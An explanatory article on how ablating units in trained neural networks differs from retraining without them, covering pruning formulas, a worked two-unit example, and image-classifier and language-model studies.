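# Ablation versus retraining: why zeroing out neurons can do more damage than training a network without them

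## What it means to remove a neuron

Ablating part of a neural network means switching it off after training to see how much worse the network performs. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often use the size of the drop to measure how important the part is. Another way to measure importance is to train a new network without the part and see how much worse that network performs. The two methods can give very different results. Removing a neuron may severely reduce a trained network's performance, even if a new network trained without that neuron performs well.

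### Units, loss and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of the ten digits, by way of a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

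h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output h is a single number, which each unit in the next layer multiplies by its own weight and adds to its other weighted inputs. In image networks a unit is usually a convolutional channel, or filter, which applies one small set of weights at every position in the image.

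The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over many examples. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss on an example is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. Many of the studies below report accuracy instead, so damage appears as a drop in the share of correct answers.

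Training starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. The correction to each weight depends on the current values of all the others. A weight in the fifth layer settles at a value that works with the fourth layer's output, while the fourth layer's weights are also adjusting to the fifth.

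Training can cause co-adaptation, which *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) describes as a unit being helpful only alongside several specific other units. The paper treats this as a fault and proposes a remedy, now known as dropout, which leaves out each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability one half on every training example, so that no unit can depend on another being present. Unlike an ordinary network, a network trained with dropout has already run with units missing.

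In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed how tightly the parts of a trained network can fit together. They trained an eight-layer image classifier, froze its first few layers, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained those on the same task. A good solution existed, since the original upper layers had been one. Accuracy recovered fully when they kept only the first one or two layers. It did not when they kept the first three, four, five or six, and the drop was largest at four and five. Letting the kept layers train along with the new ones removed the shortfall. They concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The experiment concerns whole layers, but the same training process also fits single units together.

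### Ablation, fine-tuning and retraining

Researchers speak of "removing" a unit after doing any of three quite different things.

| Operation | What changes | What stays as it was | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The unit's output, which the researcher overwrites with zero or some other value | Every other weight | One pass through the test data per unit, with no training |
| Fine-tuning after removal | The unit goes, and the remaining weights train further | The starting point: the remaining weights begin at their trained values | Part of a training run |
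| Retraining from scratch | Every weight, since a network without the unit starts again from random values | The data and the training recipe | A full training run, often several |

Ablation takes less computation than retraining, but it can still take a lot. In *Skeletonization*, published in the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Measuring this for n units and p examples takes on the order of n times p runs of the network, which they thought was enough to justify an approximation. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient that is one when the unit is working normally and zero when it is removed. They then calculated the slope of the error with respect to this coefficient at one, and used it to estimate how much the error would change if the unit were removed. Testing groups of units takes much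 more computation. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) points out that the number of combinations grows quickly when testing pairs and larger sets. A layer of 1,000 units, for example, has 499,500 pairs.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%, then silenced those units one at a time. Silencing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while silencing another lowered it by 1.4. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the drop for each class of image separately. It found that ablating one unit rarely did much to overall accuracy but did serious harm to a subset of classes.

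Engineers who prune a network, deleting weights or units to make it smaller and faster, usually fine-tune it afterward. Meyes and colleagues tried this on VGG-19, a much larger image classifier. They deleted a quarter of the filters in one of the two layers where ablation did the most damage, then trained the network further, keeping the layers nearer the input fixed so that only the rest could adapt. The immediate damage varied by up to 30 percentage points between cases. After one pass through the training data, the network was within one point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the five likeliest). Repeated rounds of deletion and training removed about 80% of the filters in the layer, and the network still recovered to within four points. The remaining weights could therefore quickly relearn most of what the ablation had destroyed.

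Retraining from scratch discards the trained network. Networks that start from different random weights end up with somewhat different losses, so one run is rarely enough; Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained 20 copies for each setting they compared. Hidden units also have no identity before training. If unit 12 of a trained network responds to vertical strokes, nothing makes unit 12 of a new network do the same, so "the same network without unit 12" can only mean a network that is one unit narrower. It makes more sense to train away something that has the same meaning in every network, such as a whole layer or a property of units. Leavitt and Morcos chose class selectivity, a unit's tendency to respond much more strongly to one class of image than to others, and added a penalty for it to the loss. In one network they cut average selectivity by a factor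 of about 2.5 with no effect on test accuracy.

Fine-tuning and retraining can give different results, even though both end with a trained network that lacks the unit. Mozer and Smolensky showed this on a small logic problem. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to reach the target on 17% of 100 runs. Networks that started with eight units and were cut one unit at a time to the same four-unit architecture, with further training after each cut, never failed. A poor result from retraining may therefore mean only that training got stuck, not that a network without the unit can't do the task.

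### Two meanings of "ablation study"

The word "ablation" comes from biology, where it means the removal of tissue. Neuroscientists have long damaged chosen parts of animal brains to see which abilities suffered. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech understanding systems. Engineers had built these systems from separate components, and it was often unclear how much each one contributed. Removing a component was a way to find out, provided the system could still run without it. Many AI programs could not, so some experimenters replaced a sophisticated component with a deliberately crude one instead of removing it entirely.

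Removing a hand-written component is much the same as never having included it. Learning makes the two different. Of the two fields that now use the term "ablation", one uses it for removing a component after training and the other for training without that component.

In machine-learning engineering, an ablation is normally a new training run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built a language model with three billion parameters, uses the word for any run that changes one thing and holds the rest constant. The change can be a removal, but it can also be a different attention mechanism or mix of training text. A typical ablation for that project trained a smaller model, with one billion parameters, for about a day and a half on eight high-end graphics processors. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which used about 115,000 processor-hours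 in total, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Because each run starts from scratch, the other weights can adjust to the change throughout training.

Interpretability researchers usually remove neurons from a trained network without retraining it. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) do this with image classifiers and compare the method directly to experimental neuroscience. Their best-known finding is that "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats, were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. Here, a neuron is "important" if deleting it does a lot of damage to the trained network. An engineer reading the same finding in a report on model design would interpret "important" differently.

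From here on, "ablation" has only the interpretability sense.

### Ablation damage and retraining cost

Two differences in loss keep the senses apart:

- **Ablation damage** is the loss of the ablated network minus the loss of the intact network.
- **Retraining cost** is the loss of a network trained from scratch without the part, minus the loss of the intact network.

Zeroing out a unit can badly damage a network even when training without that unit would do no harm. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input. A unit in the next layer multiplies that by a weight of 2, so it always receives 10, and during training its bias has settled at −10 to cancel this. The constant unit carries no information about the input, but setting its output to zero throws the next unit's sum off by 10 on every example, which could ruin the network's answers. A network trained without the constant unit has no 10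 to cancel, so the next unit's bias ends up at zero and the network performs just as well.

Mozer and Smolensky had already noticed that a bias in the next layer could replace a unit with roughly constant activity. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives the general rule that fixing a unit's output at a constant is equivalent to removing the unit and adjusting the biases of the next layer. In the made-up case, fixing the output at 5 would do no harm, so all the damage comes from choosing zero.

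Most units have outputs that vary, and for them the gap between ablation and retraining has another cause. A unit may compute something useful that other units could have learned to compute. Ablation removes that computation without giving the other units a chance to learn it, whereas training a new, smaller network spreads the computation over its units. The quick recovery of VGG-19 is consistent with this explanation, although that network was fine-tuned rather than retrained from scratch.

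Training a network without something it would otherwise learn can even improve its performance. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity in ResNet18, another image classifier, its test accuracy rose by more than two percent. They trained away a property rather than a unit, but the result shows that what a network learns doesn't always help it.

If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that a researcher could wrongly conclude that the job does not matter. Meyes and colleagues found such a pair in their digit classifier. Removing both units caused errors on more than half the examples of one digit that the network had still got right when either was removed alone.

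*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these measures for image classifiers, with parameters ranked by size. Its "neuron" is a single weight, so the results do not carry over directly to units. Some kinds of alteration to the largest 10% of weights cut accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for random weights. Chen and colleagues also set groups of large weights to zero and trained the remaining weights further. Accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level when the whole top 10% was removed, but nearly all the lasting harm came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The network recovered almost completely from the loss of the other large weights. Chen and colleagues treat sensitivity to disturbance and irreplaceability after retraining as complementary measures, neither of which can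 replace the other, and their results reasonably support this.

### What the researcher wants to know

Much of the disagreement over ablation comes from people asking different questions. Some may want to know what a unit does in a particular network, perhaps because the network is in use and they plan to edit it. The answer then depends on the network's other weights as they are, including any bias that exists only to cancel the unit's output.

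Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation cannot show whether a network needs such a unit to do the task well, because it only tests removal from a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". It also cannot show that having a property is beneficial or that networks need to learn it.

A third aim is to measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation captures. A researcher might propose, for instance, that twenty units out of several thousand carry out a certain task. The usual test is to ablate all the other units and measure how much of the performance remains. If the ablation itself distorts the sums in later layers, the explanation scores worse for a reason unrelated to whether it is true.

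Researchers hold three views on how to measure a unit's importance. The first is that they should ablate the trained network and treat the resulting damage as the measure, since that network is the object of study. The second is that a unit matters only to the extent that a network trained without it performs worse. The third is that researchers should ablate the trained network but replace the unit's activation with a value other than zero, chosen to remove the unit's information while disturbing later layers as little as possible.

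## Why zeroing costs more than removal followed by relearning

The unit that always outputs 5 is an extreme case, and for most units the difference between the damage from zeroing and the damage left after retraining is smaller. But if training always found the best weights available, retraining without a unit could never leave the network worse off than zeroing it.

### The inequality

When a researcher zeroes a hidden unit's output, the unit adds nothing to the sums computed in the next layer. Deleting the unit along with its outgoing weights would leave the same sums. The zero-ablated network is therefore one of the possible networks without the unit, and its remaining weights were learned while the unit was still there.

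Retraining from scratch looks for the lowest training loss among all the networks that lack the unit. The lowest loss in a set cannot be higher than the loss of any one member, so:

loss of the best network without the unit ≤ loss of the zero-ablated network

Subtracting the intact network's loss from both sides shows that the increase in loss after retraining is no larger than the increase after ablation. Adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero turns a narrower network into one of the original size with the same outputs. So if the intact network has the lowest possible loss for its size, no narrower network can have a lower loss, and the increase after retraining is at least zero.

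The argument works for any constant, not just zero, because fixing a unit's output at a constant amounts to removing the unit and adjusting the next layer's biases. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves that the two networks agree exactly, whatever the other units do, if the unit's output feeds directly into a weighted sum with a bias. Under that condition, mean ablation also produces a network that lacks the unit.

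Resample ablation takes one more step, because the replacement value changes from input to input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, supply it. The researcher draws the replacement independently of the input that the network is processing. Consider only the cases in which the draw comes out as some number a. Their average loss is the loss from fixing the unit at a. The overall loss is an average of such losses over all the possible draws, and an average is never lower than its smallest term. Some constant therefore does at least as well as resampling:

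best network without the unit ≤ best constant ≤ zero, mean or resample ablation

The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the original input. Some researchers replace a component's output with its output on a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. The proof does not cover this method, because that value still carries information about the original sentence, so the result is not a network that lacks the component.

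### What the proof assumes

Both sides of the inequality must use the same loss. Li and Janson measure how far the ablated model's predictions move from the original model's, rather than how far they are from the correct answers. They describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions but makes them, on average, no better or worse. Removing the noise doesn't increase the loss measured against the correct answers, but it does increase the loss measured against the original predictions. A retrained network could do badly on the second measure just because its predictions differ from the original model's, even if they are equally good.

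The loss must also be measured on the same examples used for retraining. Li and Janson note that a model may perform worse on a narrow task because this improves its performance on the rest of its data. Removing a component could then improve the narrow task, and a network retrained on all the data might do worse on that task than the ablated one.

A change in accuracy doesn't reliably show how the loss changed. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1989 pruning paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, describes removing the second-to-last layer from a digit recognizer with 10,000 parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits than before.

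The proof also concerns training loss, not test loss. A network with a higher training loss can do better on new examples, because the network that fits the training data best may also have fitted its noise. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Hassibi and Stork pruned a network for pronouncing English text (the NETtalk task) from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with a round of further training along the way. Its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

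Finally, the inequality applies to the best network without the unit, which gradient descent may not find. Mozer and Smolensky's small networks sometimes got stuck, and in some pruning experiments on larger networks, retraining from scratch does worse than fine-tuning. Retraining from scratch could end up worse than the ablated network, but fine-tuning after removal is less likely to, because it starts from the ablated network's weights. With small enough steps, gradient descent only lowers the training loss from there, so the result should be no worse than the ablated network even if training gets stuck.

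### One unit removed five ways

The inequality gives the direction of the gap but not its size. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how large the gap can be and what causes it.

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The hidden units are linear, meaning that they have no rectifier:

h₁ = x₁

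h₂ = 3 + 0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂

The unit h₁ has mean 0 and h₂ has mean 3. Both have variance 1, since 0.9² + 0.436² = 0.81 + 0.19, and their correlation is 0.9. The network outputs h₁ + h₂. Suppose this output is always correct, so any error after removing h₂ is damage caused by the removal.

| What happens to h₂ | New output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h₁ | 10 |
| Resample ablation | h₁ + h₂ from another input | 2 |
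| Mean ablation | h₁ + 3 | 1 |
| Removal, then refitting the output weight and bias | 1.9h₁ + 3 | 0.19 |
| Removal, then relearning everything | a new h₁, plus 3 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the output wrong by h₂ on each example, so the average squared error is the squared mean of h₂ plus its variance, or 9 + 1 = 10.

With resample ablation, the output is wrong by the difference between two independent values of h₂. Both have mean 3, so the constant cancels, and their variances add to give a mean squared error of 2. Resampling restores the constant but adds random variation unrelated to the current input. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves more generally that shuffling one input of a linear regression among the examples raises the squared error, on average, by twice the input's variance times its squared coefficient.

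Mean ablation replaces h₂ with its mean, 3, which removes its random variation. The output is then wrong by h₂ − 3, and the average squared error is the variance of h₂, which is 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear, as it is here. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mean may be a poor choice.

Most of the remaining error of 1 can be removed, because h₁ contains most of the information in h₂. The best linear guess at h₂ from h₁ is 3 + 0.9h₁, where the slope is the covariance of the two units (0.9) divided by the variance of h₁ (1). Raising the output weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.9 and setting the bias to 3 adds this guess to the output. The output is then missing only 0.436x₂, which has an average square of 0.19. Hooker and Mentch's formula for refitting a regression without one of its inputs gives the same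 number. It multiplies the removed input's squared coefficient by the variance that the other inputs cannot predict.

Refitting only the output layer cannot recover x₂, because h₁ does not depend on x₂. Relearning also changes the incoming weights of h₁, which lets the network use x₂ again. If h₁ becomes 1.9x₁ + 0.436x₂ and the output bias is 3, the output is correct on every example. The damage after retraining is therefore 0, compared with 10 after zero-ablation.

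The damage of 10 from zeroing h₂ depends heavily on the mean of h₂. If the mean were 30, the damage would be 901, and every other row of the table would stay the same. Removing h₁ instead does damage of 1 with zero ablation, 2 with resampling, 1 with the mean, 0.19 after refitting and 0 after relearning. Zero ablation therefore makes h₂ look ten times as important as h₁, while the other four methods give the same result for both. Zeroing h₁ does less damage than resampling it because, in this network, the damage from zeroing is the squared mean plus the variance, and the damage from resampling is twice the variance. The same is true of any unit whose squared mean is smaller than its variance.

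### The same steps in trained networks

In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) tested several of these steps on DeiT-Base, an image classifier with 81.73% accuracy. They removed half of the hidden units in its MLP layers, which are made of ordinary units like those described above. Replacing the units with zeros cut accuracy to 26.04%. Adding their mean contributions to the next layer's biases raised it to 66.40%, and ten passes of fine-tuning then raised it to 80.99%. Fine-tuning the zeroed version reached 80.62%, so the 40-point gap between zeros and means almost disappeared once the other weights could adjust.

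Berisha and colleagues removed the units whose outputs varied least, which are the ones a mean can best replace. When they chose units without this rule but still replaced them with their means, accuracy before fine-tuning was 55.19%.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) isolates the refitting step in networks with two layers of weights. After each removal, a least-squares formula gives the best output weights for the remaining units, without gradient descent. Refitting substantially reduced the number of parameters that pruning had to keep. When pruning removed whole neurons one by one, that number also stopped growing with the width of the original network. Some units had therefore seemed necessary only because the output weights of the other units had not been adjusted to compensate for their removal. Refitting changes a large part of such small networks, since the output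 layer holds about half of the weights.

In one experiment, Asiaee removed units from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a smaller relative of DeiT-Base. Before removal, DeiT-Tiny had an accuracy of 84.62% on a set of 100 image classes. Two methods that replaced units with their means kept accuracy above 83%. Refitting, which predicted the removed units from the remaining ones with linear formulas fitted to 1,024 images, reduced accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%.

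A linear formula can always reduce to a constant, so it should do at least as well as the mean on the data and loss used to fit it. In this case, both the data and the loss differed from those used for fitting. Asiaee attributes the fragility partly to fitting on small samples. The fit also used activations from only one of the positions the layer processes, and it minimized a stand-in for the final loss. Ten passes of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to at least 84.70%.

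### The cost of deleting a single weight

Pruning researchers derived a version of the inequality for single weights, with a formula for each side. Both formulas start from a network at a minimum of the training loss, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Near such a point the loss surface is shaped like a bowl. If δw is the list of changes to the weights, the loss rises by approximately

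½ δwᵀHδw

which means half the sum of H_ij δw_i δw_j over all pairs of weights i and j. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. A diagonal entry H_qq measures how steeply the loss curves upward when only weight q changes. An off-diagonal entry measures how two weights interact, and so whether changing one can offset a change in the other.

Deleting weight w_q means changing it by −w_q. If all the other weights stay fixed, only one term of the sum is left:

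cost with the others fixed = ½H_qq w_q²

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun and colleagues used this formula to rank the weights of a digit recognizer. They deleted the weights whose removal was predicted to increase the error least, then trained the rest further. For deleting one weight, the formula needs only the bowl-shaped approximation. To delete many at once, they added up the separate predicted increases and ignored interactions between weights, because the full Hessian of their network, with about 2,600 parameters, had 6.5 million entries.

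Hassibi and Stork kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the changes to the other weights that make the deletion as cheap as possible. Mathematically, it minimizes ½δwᵀHδw subject to δw_q = −w_q. The standard technique is to add a multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivatives to zero, which gives Hδw = −λe_q, where e_q is a list with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. Hence δw = −λH⁻¹e_q. The constraint then requires λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is a diagonal entry of the inverse of H. Putting this back into the loss gives:

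cost with the others adjusting = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

This increase in loss can never be more than the increase with the other weights fixed, because the minimization includes the option of leaving them unchanged. The two differ because 1/[H⁻¹]_qq equals H_qq minus a term built from the interactions between weight q and the other weights. At a minimum where H has an inverse, that term is never negative, and it is zero only if weight q interacts with no other weight.

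We can check this on the two-unit network, using half the squared error as the loss and letting only the output layer's weights and bias change. Each entry of H is then the average product of the two quantities that the corresponding weights multiply, with the bias treated as a weight on a constant input of 1.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| Bias | 0 | 3 | 1 |

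The output weight on h₂ is 1 and its diagonal entry in H is 10, so deleting that weight while keeping the others fixed raises the loss by ½ × 10 = 5, half of the zero-ablation error. The determinant of H is 0.19, and the diagonal entry of H⁻¹ for h₂ is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. When the other weights adjust, deletion raises the loss by 1/(2 × 5.26) = 0.095, which is half of 0.19. Hassibi and Stork's formula for δw raises the weight on h₁ by 0.9 and the bias by 3, just as refitting did.

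If only the bias can adjust, removing the neuron raises the loss by ½ × (10 − 3²) = ½, which is half of the mean-ablation error. Mean ablation is therefore the same calculation with every weight except the bias frozen. All these figures are exact because the loss is quadratic in the output weights.

If the incoming weights of h₁ can change too, the minimum increase in error under the quadratic formula is 0. H then has no inverse, because changes to the other weights can fully reproduce the contribution of h₂. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a tiny constant to H's diagonal.

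In this network h₂ has a single outgoing weight, so deleting that weight removes the unit, but a real unit usually has many. *S³* (2026), a paper on pruning weights in blocks, extends the formula to ½wᵀ([H⁻¹]_jj)⁻¹w, where w lists all the weights in block j and [H⁻¹]_jj is the matching block of H⁻¹. Methods for pruning large language models still use Hassibi and Stork's calculation. *ROSE* (2026) describes how they apply it one layer at a time with H = XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs. This H is the table above with sums instead of averages.

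### How well the formulas work

Le Cun and colleagues added up the estimated rise in loss from deleting each parameter. This sum predicted the actual rise well until they had deleted about 800 of 2,578 parameters. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the sum ignores interactions between parameters, which had become important. Similarly, deleting both output weights in the two-unit network is predicted to raise the loss by 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, but it actually raises it by 6.4 because the missing h₁ and h₂ tend to push the error in the same direction. In the digit recognizer, further training repaired most of the damage, and performance on both training and test data was almost unchanged with 1,500 parameters gone.

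Hassibi and Stork report strong interactions between weights in every problem they had studied. They illustrate the consequences with a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Ranking the weights by size, by Optimal Brain Damage and by Optimal Brain Surgeon gave three different weights to delete. After the Optimal Brain Surgeon deletion, that method's adjustments to the other weights brought the error to zero without further training. After either of the other deletions, even further gradient descent could not do so. The estimated increase in error with the other weights fixed was therefore misleading even as a ranking, because it favoured deleting a weight that the rest of the network could not replace.

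### Three parts of ablation damage

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, a method for pruning without fine-tuning, split the error from zeroing any group of units into separate terms. They measure this error at the output of the next weighted sum. For a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1, it comes to:

squared mean + variance that the remaining units can predict + variance that they cannot

For h₂ this is 9 + 0.81 + 0.19 = 10.

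The 9 comes from a displaced constant that carries no information about the input, and changing the bias removes it entirely. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* recommends using average values to ablate a network's memory because the network may have learned a constant offset.

The 0.81 comes from information that h₁ already carries. Mean ablation includes it in the measured damage because the weight on h₁ stays at 1. This part of the damage may be large in trained networks. Li and Janson write that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, although the relationship need not be linear. Zhang and Yang removed half of DeiT-Huge's MLP units and half of the attention dimensions covered by their pruning scheme, then folded linear predictions of the missing parts into the remaining weights. The network classified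 83.24% of images correctly without fine-tuning.

The 0.19 comes from x₂, which reaches the output only through h₂. In the example, h₁ can learn to carry x₂ instead, so retraining can recover this part too. If x₂ were connected only to h₂, the damage remaining after retraining would be 0.19 rather than 0, because no other unit could learn to supply x₂.

Resample ablation adds a further 1 to the error because it inserts an unrelated value. Li and Janson call the harm from inserting misleading information "spoofing", as opposed to "deletion".

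The split is exact only for squared error at that one weighted sum. In a deep network, the error passes through further nonlinear layers, which can shrink or magnify it.

The split also depends on which other units are present. After refitting, removing either h₁ or h₂ raises the error by only 0.19, because the remaining unit can replace most of what the removed one contributed. Removing both leaves only a bias, and the error is 3.8. Hooker and Mentch warn that refitting makes correlated inputs look less important for this reason. The most reliable check they know of is to remove such inputs in pairs and then refit.

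## The case for ablating the trained network as it stands

Retraining a network without a unit reveals little about what that unit does in the original network, because the retrained network may do the same task in another way. Its loss shows only how well a network can do without the unit. Finding out what the unit does in the original requires keeping everything else fixed, as Li and Janson state.

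McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe the idea in terms of causal inference. A trained network is a chain of functions, each of which computes one value from earlier values. Ablation replaces one function and leaves the rest unchanged. Unlike in most sciences, researchers know these functions exactly and can intervene quickly, as often as they like. Retraining gives up this advantage because it changes all the functions at once.

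Measuring the damage that remains after retraining can also fail to distinguish between units. In the earlier two-unit network, that damage is zero whichever unit is removed, so neither appears to matter, although together they produce the whole output. Large networks often have spare capacity, so many of their units could look unimportant for the same reason.

On this view, even the damage from zeroing a unit whose output never changes is a real finding, because an engineer who deletes that unit without correcting the next layer's bias will cause the same damage.

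### Deleting units from image classifiers

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to study why some networks do well on new examples while others only memorize their training data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They forced some networks to memorize by shuffling a fraction of the training labels, because a network could get those examples right only by learning them one by one.

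They then used cumulative ablation, setting more and more units to zero in random order and tracking accuracy on the training set. Networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that this is because memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a unit picked at random is more likely to hold something the network needs.

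The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with identical architecture and data, the five that did best on new examples withstood cumulative ablation better than the five that did worst. Retraining would have replaced the learned weights and so erased the difference being studied. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings.

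Morcos and colleagues used zero as the replacement value because the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks, the reverse of what happens in the linear two-unit example.

Morcos and colleagues also ablated units one at a time to test whether class-selective units matter more than others. Their selectivity index is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most and b is its average activity on the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and ablation damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even harm performance, but ablation cannot establish this, as Leavitt and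 Morcos later argued.

Part of this result comes from pooling units from different layers. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises toward the output, while ablation does more damage near the input, so pooling the layers makes selective units look less important. Nearly all of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks came from early layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked units one layer at a time in smaller networks and removed them cumulatively. Within a layer of rectifier units, more selective units were more important. Amjad and colleagues describe the contrast between the pooled and within-layer results as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined.

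### Overall accuracy and single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for judging a specialized unit. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Zeroing a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Zeroing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

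In the network's last convolutional layer, no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%, but for more than half of the units, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the overall drop but a good predictor of the drop on the worst-hit class.

Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class is likely to do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and rotated them back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single unit. Removing single units did more harm to the worst-hit class, so picking the largest of many drops does not fully explain the specialization.

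A unit's importance therefore depends on which images someone cares about, and ablation can measure it for any set of images without changing the network.

### Testing circuits in language models

Language models are structured differently from image classifiers. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block made of ordinary units. Every head and block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. The final total determines the logits.

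A circuit is a small set of components that is supposed to carry out a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used ablation to test whether circuits do this, in five models and on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's effect and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

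They did this with whole heads and MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP units. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. In the table, consistency is the share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy lost when a task's own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual units |
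|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were similar across examples, but removing the addition circuit hurt other tasks about as much as removing those tasks' own circuits did. Circuits made of units were specific to their task but had few units in common across examples.

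The results for heads and blocks show why severe damage should be interpreted cautiously. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing these blocks makes the model do badly at everything, so the damage to addition doesn't show that they are the part that does addition. Zeroing whole blocks might have caused the overlap in damage by displacing constants, but Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

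### Redundant units

Ablation does too little damage, rather than too much, when units duplicate each other, as in the pair that Meyes and colleagues found.

Suppose a network has to output a signal s with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units both output s, and the next layer multiplies each by ½ and adds them, which gives s. Zeroing one unit leaves s/2, so the average squared error is ¼. Zeroing both leaves an output of 0, so the error is 1. The errors from zeroing each unit separately add up to ½, which is half the error from zeroing both together.

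The shortfall grows with the number of copies. If n units each carry 1/n of the signal, removing one causes an error of 1/n², and the n separate errors add up to 1/n. With ten copies, the separate errors are 0.01 each and total 0.1, but removing all ten units together causes an error of 1. The shortfall can be worse for a classifier that uses only the sign of s, because removing either of two copies causes no mistakes, while removing both reduces accuracy to chance.

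Zero is already the mean of s and the best constant replacement, so even optimal ablation would increase the loss by ¼. Retraining without one of the units would increase it by 0, because the other unit's weight could double.

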